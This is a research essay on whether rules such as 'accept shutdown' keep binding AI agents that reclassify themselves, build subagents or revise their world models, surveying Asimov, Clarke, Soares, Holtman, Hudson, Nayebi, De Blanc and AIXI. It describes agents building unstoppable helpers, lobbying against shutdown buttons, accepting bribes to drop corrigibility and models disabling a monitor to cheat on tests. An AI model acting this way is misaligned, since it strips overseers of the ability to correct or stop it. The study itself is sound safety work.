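A robot's makers can also change who counts as human. Clarke points out that a robot's definition of a human could refer to skin colour, height or accent, so whoever controls the definition controls whom the robot may hurt. In one of Asimov's later novels, the robots reject such narrow definitions and settle on "all members of the species, Homo sapiens". That definition would also have excluded the Georges, because education doesn't change an agent's species.

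### Letting someone else classify the agent

One repair is to have someone other than the agent judge whether it is an AI system, as a court does when a driver misclassifies his van. A public authority could keep a register of AI systems, and each system's instructions could include the line "you are on the register". The rule would still be a single public text about a class, but the agent would no longer have to work out whether it belonged, because the line would supply the missing premise in a form the agent can apply to itself.

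The agent must treat the entry as final, though. If the entry is only evidence, an agent as confident as George Ten will weigh it against its own arguments and may overrule it. The classification also has to arrive in time. The medical report in Kesarovski's story is correct, but the novelist is already dead by the time the android accepts that it must be a robot, even though it can't understand how.

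The story of the robot politician shows that a registrar needs to know more than how an agent behaves. Records of how the system was built would usually settle the matter, but not for hybrids. Clarke observes that a cyborg may be seen either as a human with machine parts or as a machine with biological ones, and an independent registrar is no better placed than the cyborg to know which is right. The registrar can only make the answer consistent. A dishonest registrar could also abuse that power by leaving a favoured company's systems off the list.

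An agent can also start a helper that finishes its work and disappears within seconds, before any authority has looked at it. Automatic registration would solve this problem for helpers started through channels that the authority controls. Clarke reports Asimov's warning that checking compliance would become harder once robots designed and built other robots.

### Defining the class by origin

The rule could instead define an AI system by its origin, as anything that started as a computer program made by people, whatever it has become since. No later event can change how something started, so an agent that gains an organic body, a law degree or a conviction that it is human is still an AI system. The Georges' argument also fails against this definition, because being well educated doesn't change where they came from.

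Defining an AI system by its origin settles what it is, but the system can still be wrong about its origin. Kesarovski's investigator asks the android when and where it was born. It brushes the question aside and says that during the night it began to remember being a robot. Later it wonders what would have happened to its mind if somebody had stopped it at the hotel door and asked for its date of birth. The question might have saved the novelist, because the android had a false idea of what it was but apparently no false history to support it. An agent whose maker had also given it memories of a childhood would have answered easily. Definition by origin therefore works best when somebody outside the agent keeps the records.

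Uploads, which are human minds copied into software, are the hardest case. If an upload's origin is the person, it is human and falls outside the rule, even if it can copy itself and run at a thousand times human speed, abilities the rule may have been meant to control. If its origin is the program that runs the scan, it is an AI system, and a citizen who is uploaded becomes subject to shutdown. The definition doesn't specify which origin counts. Hybrids raise the same question whenever their parts have different histories.

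Agents made by agents slip through the wording above, because people did not make them. The obvious amendment has two clauses:

- A program made by people to choose its own actions is an AI system.
- Anything that an AI system makes is also an AI system.

The second clause also applies to whatever the new system makes, so every later generation belongs to the class from the moment it starts. But "anything" is too broad. If an AI system writes a four-line script to rename files, the script becomes an AI system with its own limit of 100 units. If "anything" is narrowed to "any agent", the maker can call its helper a script, which is the gap already noted in inheritance rules. "Makes" is also vague, since it could mean writing every line of a helper, changing one line of a program that people wrote, or only starting the program.

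### Treating doubtful members as bound

A third approach is to assume that the agent will be unsure whether it is an AI system, and to specify what it should do in that case. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that it is one. If it obeys the rule and turns out not to be an AI system, it has complied unnecessarily, for a loss of, say, 10. If it ignores the rule and turns out to be one, it has wrongly exempted itself, for a loss of 1,000. Correct choices have a loss of zero.

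Obeying the rule is a mistake in the 30% of cases where the agent is not an AI system, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Ignoring the rule is a mistake in the other 70%, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 1,000 = 700, so the agent should obey.

Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to being an AI system, *C* the loss from complying needlessly, and *W* the loss from wrongly exempting itself. Obeying has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pW*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *W*). If *C* is 10 and *W* is 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, just under 1%.

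| How sure the agent is that it is an AI system | Expected cost of obeying | Expected cost of ignoring the rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 700 | Obey |
| 40% | 6 | 400 | Obey |
| 1% | 9.9 | 10 | Obey, narrowly |
| 0.5% | 9.95 | 5 | Ignore |

An agent that is 70% sure the rule covers it would obey even if it simply acted on the likelier answer. The calculation makes a difference at 40%, where such an agent would think itself exempt. It also gives some protection against persuasion, since an agent talked down from 70% to 20% would still obey. How easily a real language model's estimate can be shifted is a question for the experiments on models' self-classification.

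The agent should not decide for itself how bad each outcome would be. If it rates wrongful exemption at only 4, ignoring the rule has an expected loss of 2.8, less than the 3 for obeying, so it can exempt itself while still 70% sure that it is an AI system. Its makers could fix these values in advance, or skip the calculation and tell it to obey whenever it has any doubt. Neither approach would have stopped Kesarovski's first android, which had no doubt about what it was.

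The figures also assume that needless compliance does little harm. That is usually true of a prohibition, which only leaves some work undone, but it can be badly wrong for a rule that demands action. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that it belongs to the class that must prevent harm to humanity, and it can do so only by seizing a military base. If seizing the base needlessly would cause a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 3,000 from obeying the rule and 700 from ignoring it. The threshold for obeying rises to about 91%, so the agent should not seize the base.

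An uploaded human faces a similar problem with the rule "AI systems must accept shutdown". If the upload is a person, complying needlessly may end a life, and a default of obeying when in doubt would require that sacrifice because a definition is unsettled. In Cory Doctorow's story "I, Row-Boat" (2006), according to SF Encyclopedia, robots and uploaded beings freely choose to live by the three laws as a kind of religion. Nobody has to decide which class they belong to, but the laws then cover only those who choose to follow them.

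Doubt about who counts as human needs separate treatment, because the cautious choice differs between laws. If George Ten is 70% sure that George Nine is human, caution under the First Law means avoiding injury to it. Under the Second Law, caution means refusing its orders, or at least checking them with someone who is clearly human. A rule to treat doubtful cases as human would protect George Nine, but it would also require George Ten to obey it.

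A simple helper may have no estimate of what it is, and so no probability to put into the formula. Whoever starts it has to decide whether the rule covers it. If another agent starts it, that agent has the most to gain from wrongly deciding that the rule doesn't, because it would get more done with an unlimited helper. Clarke proposed a separate law for robots that build robots, which puts the duty on the builder.

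## The case for rules that pass to whatever the agent builds

An inheritance rule passes from an agent to whatever it builds. If the agent has to accept shutdown, so does any helper it builds, whether or not anybody counts the helper as an AI system. How the helper classifies itself makes no difference either, because its version of the rule also says "I", which refers to the helper whatever kind of system it is.

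An agent that builds a helper is well placed to pass the rule on. It usually knows how the helper works, and it can add the rule before the helper has done anything, whereas a registrar or an inspector has to find the helper first.

The maker has to pass on the rule with "I" left in place, as in "I accept shutdown". If agent 1 instead gives its helper the rule "agent 1 accepts shutdown", the rule doesn't cover the helper's own shutdown.

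### Clarke's Procreation Law

Clarke added a Procreation Law to Asimov's laws, which forbids a robot to take "any part in the design or manufacture of a robot" unless the Laws of Robotics govern the new robot's actions. Asimov's stories require the laws to bind every robot at all times. Banning human manufacturers from making exempt robots would be enough as long as people built the robots, but Clarke expected that in a world with many robots, other robots would build them.

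The Procreation Law is itself one of the laws that a new robot must have, so it can last for any number of generations. The rule "I build only robots that accept shutdown" would last for only one, because the second robot would accept shutdown but could build a third that did not.

The words "any part" prevent robots from evading the law by dividing the work, since even a robot that only tests the joints of an exempt robot breaks it. Elsewhere in the article, Clarke states the requirement more broadly, banning any act that could result in a robot escaping the laws. That would also cover tampering with an existing robot. But a great many harmless acts *could* have that result, so a robot would find the broader ban much harder to follow.

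Clarke also proposed a Meta-Law, under which a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions. A robot built without the laws would presumably lack this one too, so something else in the machine would have to detect the fault and immobilise it. Clarke thought this might strain both the technology and the underlying science. He concluded that robots' behaviour can't be fully automated and depends on an outside party to design and maintain them.

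### Why a corrigible agent might build incorrigible ones

Soares and colleagues similarly require that a corrigible agent create new agents only if those are corrigible too. They warn that once a capable system has created subsystems, people may find it very difficult to correct the system without its cooperation. They look for goals that would give the agent an incentive to meet this requirement.

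Their model agent has a shutdown button and two utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are for the agent's goals. One covers normal work and the other covers shutdown. A method called utility indifference compensates the agent for being shut down, so that it has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. The compensation for an action *a* is:

f(*a*) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses)

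The trouble is that this also compensates the agent for damage that it does to its own shutdown. In one of their examples, an agent writes the software for heavy construction machinery and can choose whether the machines will stop on command. With made-up numbers, the choice might look like this:

| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
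| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 100 | 1,101 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 101 |

The agent values machines that ignore the shutdown button at 101, whether or not anyone presses it, and machines that obey it at 100, so it builds the ones that ignore it. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do this however small the difference in value and however bad the consequences at shutdown. The agent itself would still shut down on request, so its obedience is no evidence that the machines it builds would obey.

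Telling the agent to preserve its ability to shut down no matter what would not solve the problem, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it still could. Somebody has to decide how much effort the agent should spend on preserving that ability.

### Holtman's second assembly line

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that faces this kind of choice. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people press a button to end petrol production, and the agent then loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can also give up a little production to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

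At the third step, it may build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and has a subagent in charge. One version of the subagent stops when the main agent sends it a signal. The other can't process the signal and goes on making petrol cars whatever happens. Both cost the same. Holtman compared four designs for the main agent:

| Design of the main agent | Line it builds | Does it lobby to delay the button? |
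|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes, at most steps |
| Full correction | Indifferent between the two | No |
| Full correction plus a penalty | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the correction | Stoppable | A little |

The "correction" is a refined form of the compensation in the construction example. Without it, the agent chooses the stoppable line only because it foresees losing points on petrol cars after the press, and it tries to delay the press for the same reason. Full correction removes both motives. With 90% correction, the agent still cares enough about the period after the press to choose the stoppable line, but also enough to lobby.

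The penalty gives the best result. It subtracts 10,000 points whenever an agent with the post-button goals, taking over at that moment, could not expect to score at least 5. Building an unstoppable line triggers the penalty because the line would lose that agent 20 points at every step, while the original line could earn only 10 from electric cars.

This test is easy because the two lines cost the same. Before anyone presses the button, the fully corrected agent without the penalty acts as if nobody ever will, so it would choose the unstoppable line if that line were even slightly cheaper. The agent with the penalty would choose the stoppable line even if it cost a good deal more.

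The subagent is also "stoppable" only in a narrow sense, because it obeys the main agent that made it, not the people with the button. In the simulation, the main agent keeps running after the button is pressed, so it can send the stop signal. If the button had switched the main agent off immediately, nothing would have been left to stop the second line.

The penalty has a gap, too. Suppose the subagent makes only petrol engines. The post-button goals count finished cars, so the agent loses no points for an unstoppable engine line, and none of the four designs has a reason to avoid one. Holtman suggests that an agent unsure of its future tasks would want helpers that it could stop and redirect. He also suggests that society could make components with a stop function the cheapest on the market. His proof that the design is corrigible assumes that the agent's own interest in controllable helpers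 is enough to meet the requirement about created agents. This assumption is plausible but unproven, and it fails whenever an unstoppable helper would be more useful to the agent.

### Hudson's recursive transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) constructs a corrigible version of almost any goal. In the basic construction, the agent first gets a free way to refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, so it has no reason to spend resources on preventing them another way. It then receives the reward it would have expected from its action if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Accepting therefore always earns slightly more reward than refusing.

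The recursive version extends this to every agent that descends from the first. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives its holder a reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible. Like Clarke's law, the definition refers to itself and so covers every generation. In slightly simplified notation, the reward comes from two formulas:

P(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − δₚ · N(*a*)

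R(*s*, *aᵢ*) = P(*s*, *a*₀) + δ · *i*

The terms mean the following:

- *s* is the current state of the world and *a* is an action. The label *i* is 0 if the agent refuses updates while acting and 1 if it accepts them.
- Q(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the agent expects from the action under its original goal, with later rewards discounted.
- N(*a*) is 1 if the action creates an agent that is not recursively corrigible, and 0 otherwise.
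- δₚ is a penalty larger than the difference between the best and worst values that Q can take.
- P(*s*, *a*₀) is the penalised value of the action, worked out as if the agent refused updates.
- δ is the bonus for accepting them.

For example, suppose Q always lies between 0 and 100, the penalty is 101 and the bonus is 1. An incorrigible helper is worth 90 under the original goal. A corrigible helper takes longer to build and is worth 80, and working alone is worth 50.

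| Option | Q | After the penalty | Reward for refusing updates | Reward for accepting updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an incorrigible helper | 90 | −11 | −11 | −10 |
| Build a corrigible helper | 80 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| Work alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 |

The agent builds the corrigible helper and accepts updates. Because the penalty exceeds the whole range of Q, no incorrigible helper can be useful enough to outweigh it. Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its descendants. Without that option, the agent might prefer to work alone, because people might redirect a corrigible helper away from the original goal.

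Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and that it does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. But the proof measures performance by the *penalised* goal, so it does not count as a loss the 10 extra points that an incorrigible helper would have brought the agent in the example.

The proof also takes N, the full list of actions that create an agent of the wrong kind, as given. Hudson says that fully defining such actions is beyond the paper's scope and suggests, as a short-term approximation, counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss an agent that starts an existing model with new instructions, because doing so involves no training.

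Hudson's experiments support the basic transformation. Three language models took coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models were told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When they were told to pursue the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. No agent in these experiments could create another, so only the proof supports the recursive version.

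### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds inheritance into the act of creation. His agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a human to approve each action.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each objective has a score, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. The weights are far enough apart that gains on lower-priority objectives can't make up for a breach of a higher-priority one. If the task score runs from −1 to 1, weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 16 points. The agent could gain at most 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on reversibility and 2 on the task, or 13 in total, so it scores higher by waiting.

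One available action, "spawn", starts a new process from source code, a trained network or a prompt, so it covers the case that Hudson's approximation misses. Nayebi defines spawn so that the new process receives the same five objectives.

His Theorem 3 concerns an agent of this kind that runs for *T* rounds and has learned its objectives imperfectly. It counts as a failure any round in which the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step. The probability of at least one failure is no more than ε × C × G, where:

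- ε combines two errors. The control error is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best possible plan. The model error is the largest gap, in any situation, between the learned score for a round and the true one. The formula is ε = control error + 4 × model error / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before.
- C depends on the safety margins, such as the 3 points between 16 and 13. It is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over three margins Δ, where ε₀ is the most that later rounds could be worth to the agent. Wider margins make C smaller.
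- G is 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ... + 1/γᵀ⁻¹, which grows with the number of rounds.

If the agent learned its objectives perfectly and planned perfectly, ε would be zero and it would never fail. With any error, the bound weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. At γ = 0.9, G is about 17 for ten rounds but about 339,000 for a hundred. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% over a hundred rounds would require ε × C to be below about 0.00000003.

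The theorem also requires every margin to be larger than ε₀, so the agent has to care little about the future. Nayebi states in an appendix that suitable weights exist for γ up to one third in the most favourable case, and proposes capping the rewards for larger γ. But the definitions appear to require γ to be below one ninth. The first four weights add up to more than four times the fourth, which makes ε₀ more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times the fourth weight. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, so it can exceed ε₀ only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1. With γ that low, the agent gives the next round less than an eighth of the weight of the present one, which suits few of the long tasks that people would want subagents for.

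The second part of the theorem concerns gradual loss of control, measured on a meter from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ in *T* rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2*T*). For a level of 0.9 over ten rounds, this bound is 96%, which offers little reassurance. The third part gives conditions under which people are better off with the agent than if they had shut it down at the start.

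The theorem assumes inheritance by descendants and does not derive it, and its bound covers only the agent's own failures. If the same bound applied separately to each of nine subagents, the chance of a failure by the agent or any subagent could be up to ten times as high. Nayebi's result still shows a designer what has to be accurate and how accurate it has to be, but a learned system is unlikely to come close to the required accuracy over a long run.

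### What counts as making an agent

All three formal treatments still require someone to decide what counts as made by the agent. Hudson needs a list of actions, and Nayebi's guarantee covers only what the agent starts through "spawn". Holtman says a penalty for unstoppable subagents would work only if its author had defined, with almost no gaps, when a subagent counts as the agent's own creation and when it counts as stopped.

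Holtman gives a hobby club as an example of a hard case. The factory agent founds and funds a club whose human members enjoy building petrol engines, and uses the engines in its cars. When people press the button, the agent will probably stop funding the club. It is much less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting another with their own money. The agent created the club, and the club works for it, but nobody would want the members to inherit a duty to accept shutdown. Holtman suggests starting from property rights, so that "stop" would apply only to what the agent owns.

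An inheritance rule would not apply when an agent delegates work to an agent that already exists, as many deployed systems now do. Clarke's wording, "any part in the design or manufacture", would not cover this either. An agent may also make another by accident, as Demski and Garrabrant warn, and it can't pass a rule to something it doesn't know exists.

These difficulties resemble the ones about who counts as an AI system, but they are somewhat easier to manage. "Did I start this process?" is a question about an event that can usually be checked in a log, whereas people may still disagree about what an AI system is even when they know all the events. A designer can also choose a broad answer, such as "every process that I start", but the rules would then also apply to four-line scripts that can't use them.

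Even if every agent has the rule and obeys it, together they may cause the outcome it was meant to prevent. Clarke describes an Asimov story in which a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. The drinker dies of poisoning. Both robots had the First Law, and neither knew it was doing harm. An agent could get the same result by splitting a forbidden job among several ignorant helpers. An attribution rule would hold the agent that made the helpers responsible for the whole job. Stuart Armstrong's results on subagents cast doubt on this approach.

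### How a rule can weaken over generations

Clarke's chain depends on every maker passing the rule on intact. If each maker does so 99% of the time, the rule has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. An agent without the rule has no duty to give it to the agents it makes, so once the rule has disappeared from a line of descent, only somebody outside that line is likely to restore it.

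An agent may also give the rule up for a good enough offer. Holtman tests this with a creature he calls the Bribal Cat, which offers the factory agent free petrol cars if it turns itself into a successor without the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. It follows the rule until it makes the change, but the rule does not make it value a successor's obedience above six cars. The successor immediately starts lobbying against the button.

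With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, the agent takes a larger bribe to sway. It refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Holtman warns that a much larger penalty would make the agent use a lot of resources to protect its reward function from unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes. The agent would also be easy to blackmail, because it would hand over two cars to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function otherwise, even if the threat was not very believable.

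Some changes are harder to notice because they make no difference at first. Holtman's agent is indifferent to whether its successor values an electric car at 1 point or 1.5, since petrol cars earn 2 and both agents would build those. Suppose the factory later becomes able to build 15 electric cars in the time it takes to build 10 petrol ones. The original would still prefer petrol, by 20 points to 15, but the successor would switch to electric, by 22.5 to 20. Holtman's proofs use an agent that chooses an exact copy of its reward function whenever that is among its best options. The same precaution would help with an inherited rule, which is less likely to drift over generations if each maker copies the text exactly than if it restates the rule in its own words.

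### Checking a successor more capable than its maker

Before switching on a new agent, a careful maker would want to confirm that it will keep the rule. But Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs some other program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. A program that could always predict the misbehaviour could also determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

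A maker can avoid having to judge every possible agent, though, by building only designs that it can check. It can also limit the check to a fixed number of steps, for which Nayebi shows that an efficient randomised test exists. The difficulty returns if the maker wants a successor more capable than itself. It can't work through everything that such a successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning.

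Researchers call this the tiling problem, after the way identical tiles can cover a floor without end. An agent's property "tiles" if the agent will build successors that have the same property and will do the same in turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied it in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs, and found an obstacle. In outline:

1. The maker may take an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe.
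2. It wants to build a successor with the same rule. It can't predict the successor's actions, but it knows that each will come with a proof of safety in T.
3. To prove that building the successor is safe, the maker therefore needs the general principle "if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves a statement, the statement is true" only for statements that T already proves.
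5. The maker therefore gets the principle only for actions that it could have proved safe itself, which is no help with a successor whose actions it can't predict.

The maker could use a stronger system that proves T reliable. But its successor would then reason in T, which is weaker, and would have to give its own successor a system weaker still. Each generation could trust only a less capable reasoner than itself, when the maker wanted a more capable one.

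The obstacle depends on the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Armstrong noticed it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. This is encouraging, since nobody builds language models to act only on proofs. But an agent that relies on high confidence still accepts some risk with each successor, and a 1% risk per generation adds up over a hundred generations, as it did in the copying example.

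The obstacle also matters less for a narrow rule than for a broad one. A maker that gives its successor the rule "do only what is safe" has to trust the successor's judgement about everything, whereas "accept shutdown" can rest partly on a mechanism that the maker can inspect. In one mechanism Holtman describes, an agent may keep its current goals only while it receives regular signed messages from a control centre, and it treats a missing message as a press of the shutdown button. A maker could install this in its successor and test it without predicting anything else the successor would do. But a successor more capable than its maker might be able to steal the signing key and send itself the messages, so the maker would still need reason to believe that it won't try.

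## What happens to each rule when the agent's model of the world changes

A rule can stop binding an agent even if its wording stays the same, because the words may no longer match anything in the agent's model of the world. De Blanc separates uncertainty about which state the world is in from uncertainty about which model of the world is correct. An agent that merely reclassifies itself changes its belief about the state. In an ontological crisis, the agent replaces the model itself, and the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to an AI system.

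### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's agent has a utility function that gives a score to every state in its old ontology. When it adopts a new ontology, it has no scores for the new states, so it can't plan. His remedy is a map, φ, from each new state to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each. The new state's score is the average of the old states' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

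To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. He chooses the pair so that either model can stand in for the other. Suppose the agent is in some new state and moves right. It can predict the result directly in the new model, or it can translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back. Good maps make the two predictions agree. De Blanc's method looks for the maps that minimise the total disagreement:

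Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

- Tˣ holds the probabilities of each next state after action *x*, and A holds the probabilities of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero when the two are identical.
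- A product such as φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ runs from right to left: translate, predict, translate back.

This formula doesn't use the states' names, because De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on how the states behave. An agent that just renames "AI system" in its new model would therefore end up with the same rule.

### The corridor with an extra square

In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

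De Blanc's program searched for the two maps from random starting points and reached several different answers. The table shows the best φ from ten runs. The last column shows how the same map would treat a prohibition that is not in his paper, "keep off the third square".

| New square | Old square it maps to | Score under the goal | Weight of the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
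| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. The ends were easy to match because they look different from every other square.

The translation is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. If the agent translates the old second square into the new model and back, it returns to the second square with a probability of 85%, but the new middle square, translated into the old model and back, returns to itself with a probability of only 28%. This also makes predictions less accurate. Moving right from the middle square always leads to square 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives that result a probability of only 36% and gives the right end almost 50%. The added rule, which was absolute in the old corridor, now half-applies to one square.

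De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. In the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. The choice made little difference to the agent's goal here, but it could matter a good deal to the added rule, since another measure might give the middle square a different weight.

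### When "AI system" splits or merges

De Blanc translated goals, not rules, and he did not consider the terms "this system" or "AI system". Extending his method to "AI system" requires a simplification, treating the kind of thing an agent is as if it were a square in the corridor. Suppose that an AI system loses 1,000 points for breaking the rule "every AI system uses no more than 100 units", and that an agent could gain 600 points by going over the limit.

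In the mildest case, the agent's new model divides AI systems into trained networks and hand-written planners. The agent is certain that both are AI systems, so the rule about AI systems covers both, and the agent complies.

The new model might instead contain a kind that falls between two old ones, as the middle square did. An agent that is partly a trained network and partly a conventional program might count half as an "AI system" and half as an "ordinary program", which the rule doesn't cover. That halves the expected penalty for a breach to 500 points, so the agent comes out 100 points ahead by going over the limit, even though the rule is still in place.

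Merging two kinds is worse. Suppose the new model has a single kind, "software", which maps 20% to "AI system" and 80% to "ordinary program". The penalty for a breach is then 200 points, a fifth of its former size, and it also applies to ordinary programs such as spreadsheets. The agent can't recover the old distinction by studying software more closely, because its new model no longer contains it.

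The makers could tell the agent to treat any kind that maps even slightly to "AI system" as fully bound, much as they could tell an agent unsure of its membership to obey. That would keep the rule in force in both cases, but the rule would also limit ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

De Blanc's decision to ignore names creates another difficulty. Suppose an AI system and an uploaded human would respond identically to every action from now on, and differ in the old model only by origin. A map that swaps the two then gets the same score as one that doesn't, so the method could move the limit from the AI system to the upload. This kind of translation can therefore easily lose a definition by origin, which no later event can falsify.

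A rule that begins "I use no more than 100 units" contains no word for what kind of system the agent is, so none of these changes affects whom it binds.

### When "this system" turns out to be several machines, or a part

A discovery about the agent's own boundaries is a harder test for the rule about "this system". De Blanc's method partly protects the rule, because he assumes that the agent's possible inputs and outputs are fixed features of its body and are the same in both models. If "this system" means "whatever produces these outputs", the phrase refers to something in the new model without translation.

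An agent that believed it ran on one machine might learn that it runs on three, which perform the same computation in step while a circuit outputs the majority answer. "This system" now refers to all three machines, because all three produce the output. It is less clear how the limit of 100 units applies. Each machine's counter reads 73, so the cluster has spent 219 units. The map matches this state to the old one in which a single counter read 73, because the two states behave alike. The translated rule therefore allows each counter to reach 100, and the cluster may spend 300 units in total. If the machines had divided the work instead, their counters would have to be added together, and the total limit would still be 100.

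If each machine has its own inputs and outputs, the agent has discovered copies of itself. Copies raise separate questions about whom a commitment binds.

Suppose a planning program believes it sends emails, then learns that it only writes instructions, which a second program usually carries out. Its rule was "I do not send customer data outside the company". Read literally in the new model, the rule forbids nothing the planner does. De Blanc's map gives a better answer because it matches an instruction that the second program carries out to "I sent it", and one that it blocks to "I did not". If the second program carries out 90% of instructions and the penalty for a breach is 1,000 points, writing the instruction has an expected penalty of 900 points, so the planner has almost as much reason to hold back as before.

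"This system" could also have meant the two programs together, since the agent's old model of the world did not separate them. The rule ties "this system" to its outputs, which suggests the planner if those outputs are the planner's instructions, but the pair if they are emails. *The Pando Problem*, an essay about what counts as an individual AI, lists further candidates, including a model and a family of models that a developer keeps updating under one name.

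| What the agent learns | Referent of "AI system" | Referent of "this system" |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems come in several kinds | All the new kinds | Unchanged |
| Its own kind falls between two old ones | Partly includes the agent | Unchanged |
| AI systems and ordinary programs are one kind | Lost | Unchanged |
| It runs on three machines with one output | One system or three, depending on how the new model counts | All three together |
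| It is one part of a larger agent | The part, the whole or both | The part or the whole, depending on where its outputs end |

### AIXI, an agent outside its own world

Some idealised agents are missing from their own models of the world even before those models change. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that its experience contradicts and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest.

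Each of those programs takes AIXI's actions as input and describes the world that receives them, not the process that chooses them. AIXI considers only computer programs, and no computer program can compute what AIXI does, so none of them could describe that process fully. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. In this comparison, events in the game can't rewrite the player.

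People disagree about how much AIXI misses. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI lacks the kind of self-model it would need to assign realistic probabilities to being a physical thing. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI in the essay's dialogue, replies that if the simplest explanation of AIXI's experience includes some of its own hardware, AIXI will come to believe in that hardware as anyone else would.

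Xia's reply partly rescues a category-based rule. AIXI could learn that a certain machine is an AI system and that the machine does whatever AIXI outputs, which is close to the missing premise "I am an AI system". But AIXI would know the machine only as an object it controls. It could predict that an anvil would flatten the machine, but not that the anvil would stop AIXI from choosing actions.

A self-indexed rule about outputs doesn't have to depend on the agent's model of the world. If AIXI's makers removed a forbidden command from the list of actions it chooses between, AIXI would never issue that command, whatever it believed about the world.

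Researchers have tried several ways of putting such an agent into its own model. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which treats its actions and observations as a single sequence that it tries to predict. They test it in a world that repeats each action back as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to its actual observations shrinks towards zero, although a person would spot the pattern at once. A standard adjustment, which makes its probabilities add up to one, lets it learn any deterministic world. The failure result also assumes worst-case actions, which joint AIXI might never choose.

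They think more highly of reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. But it still has unlimited computing power, so they are unsure how it would handle self-improvement.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and predict their own actions along with everything else. A universe that contains several similar agents has a shorter description than one whose agents are all different, so the agent gives it more weight. The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence of what similar agents will do. It has a working idea of "agents like me" that doesn't depend on any name for the class. The paper uses this idea to explain cooperation and does not examine whether a rule about such agents would still bind after the agent's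 model changed.

Rules can be harder to evaluate when the agent's model includes the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows what it will do gives every other action a probability of zero. If it calculates the value of one of those actions by conditioning on taking it, it has to divide by zero. An agent that was certain it would keep its rule would then have no defined value for breaking it, and so no sound way to compare breaking the rule with keeping it.

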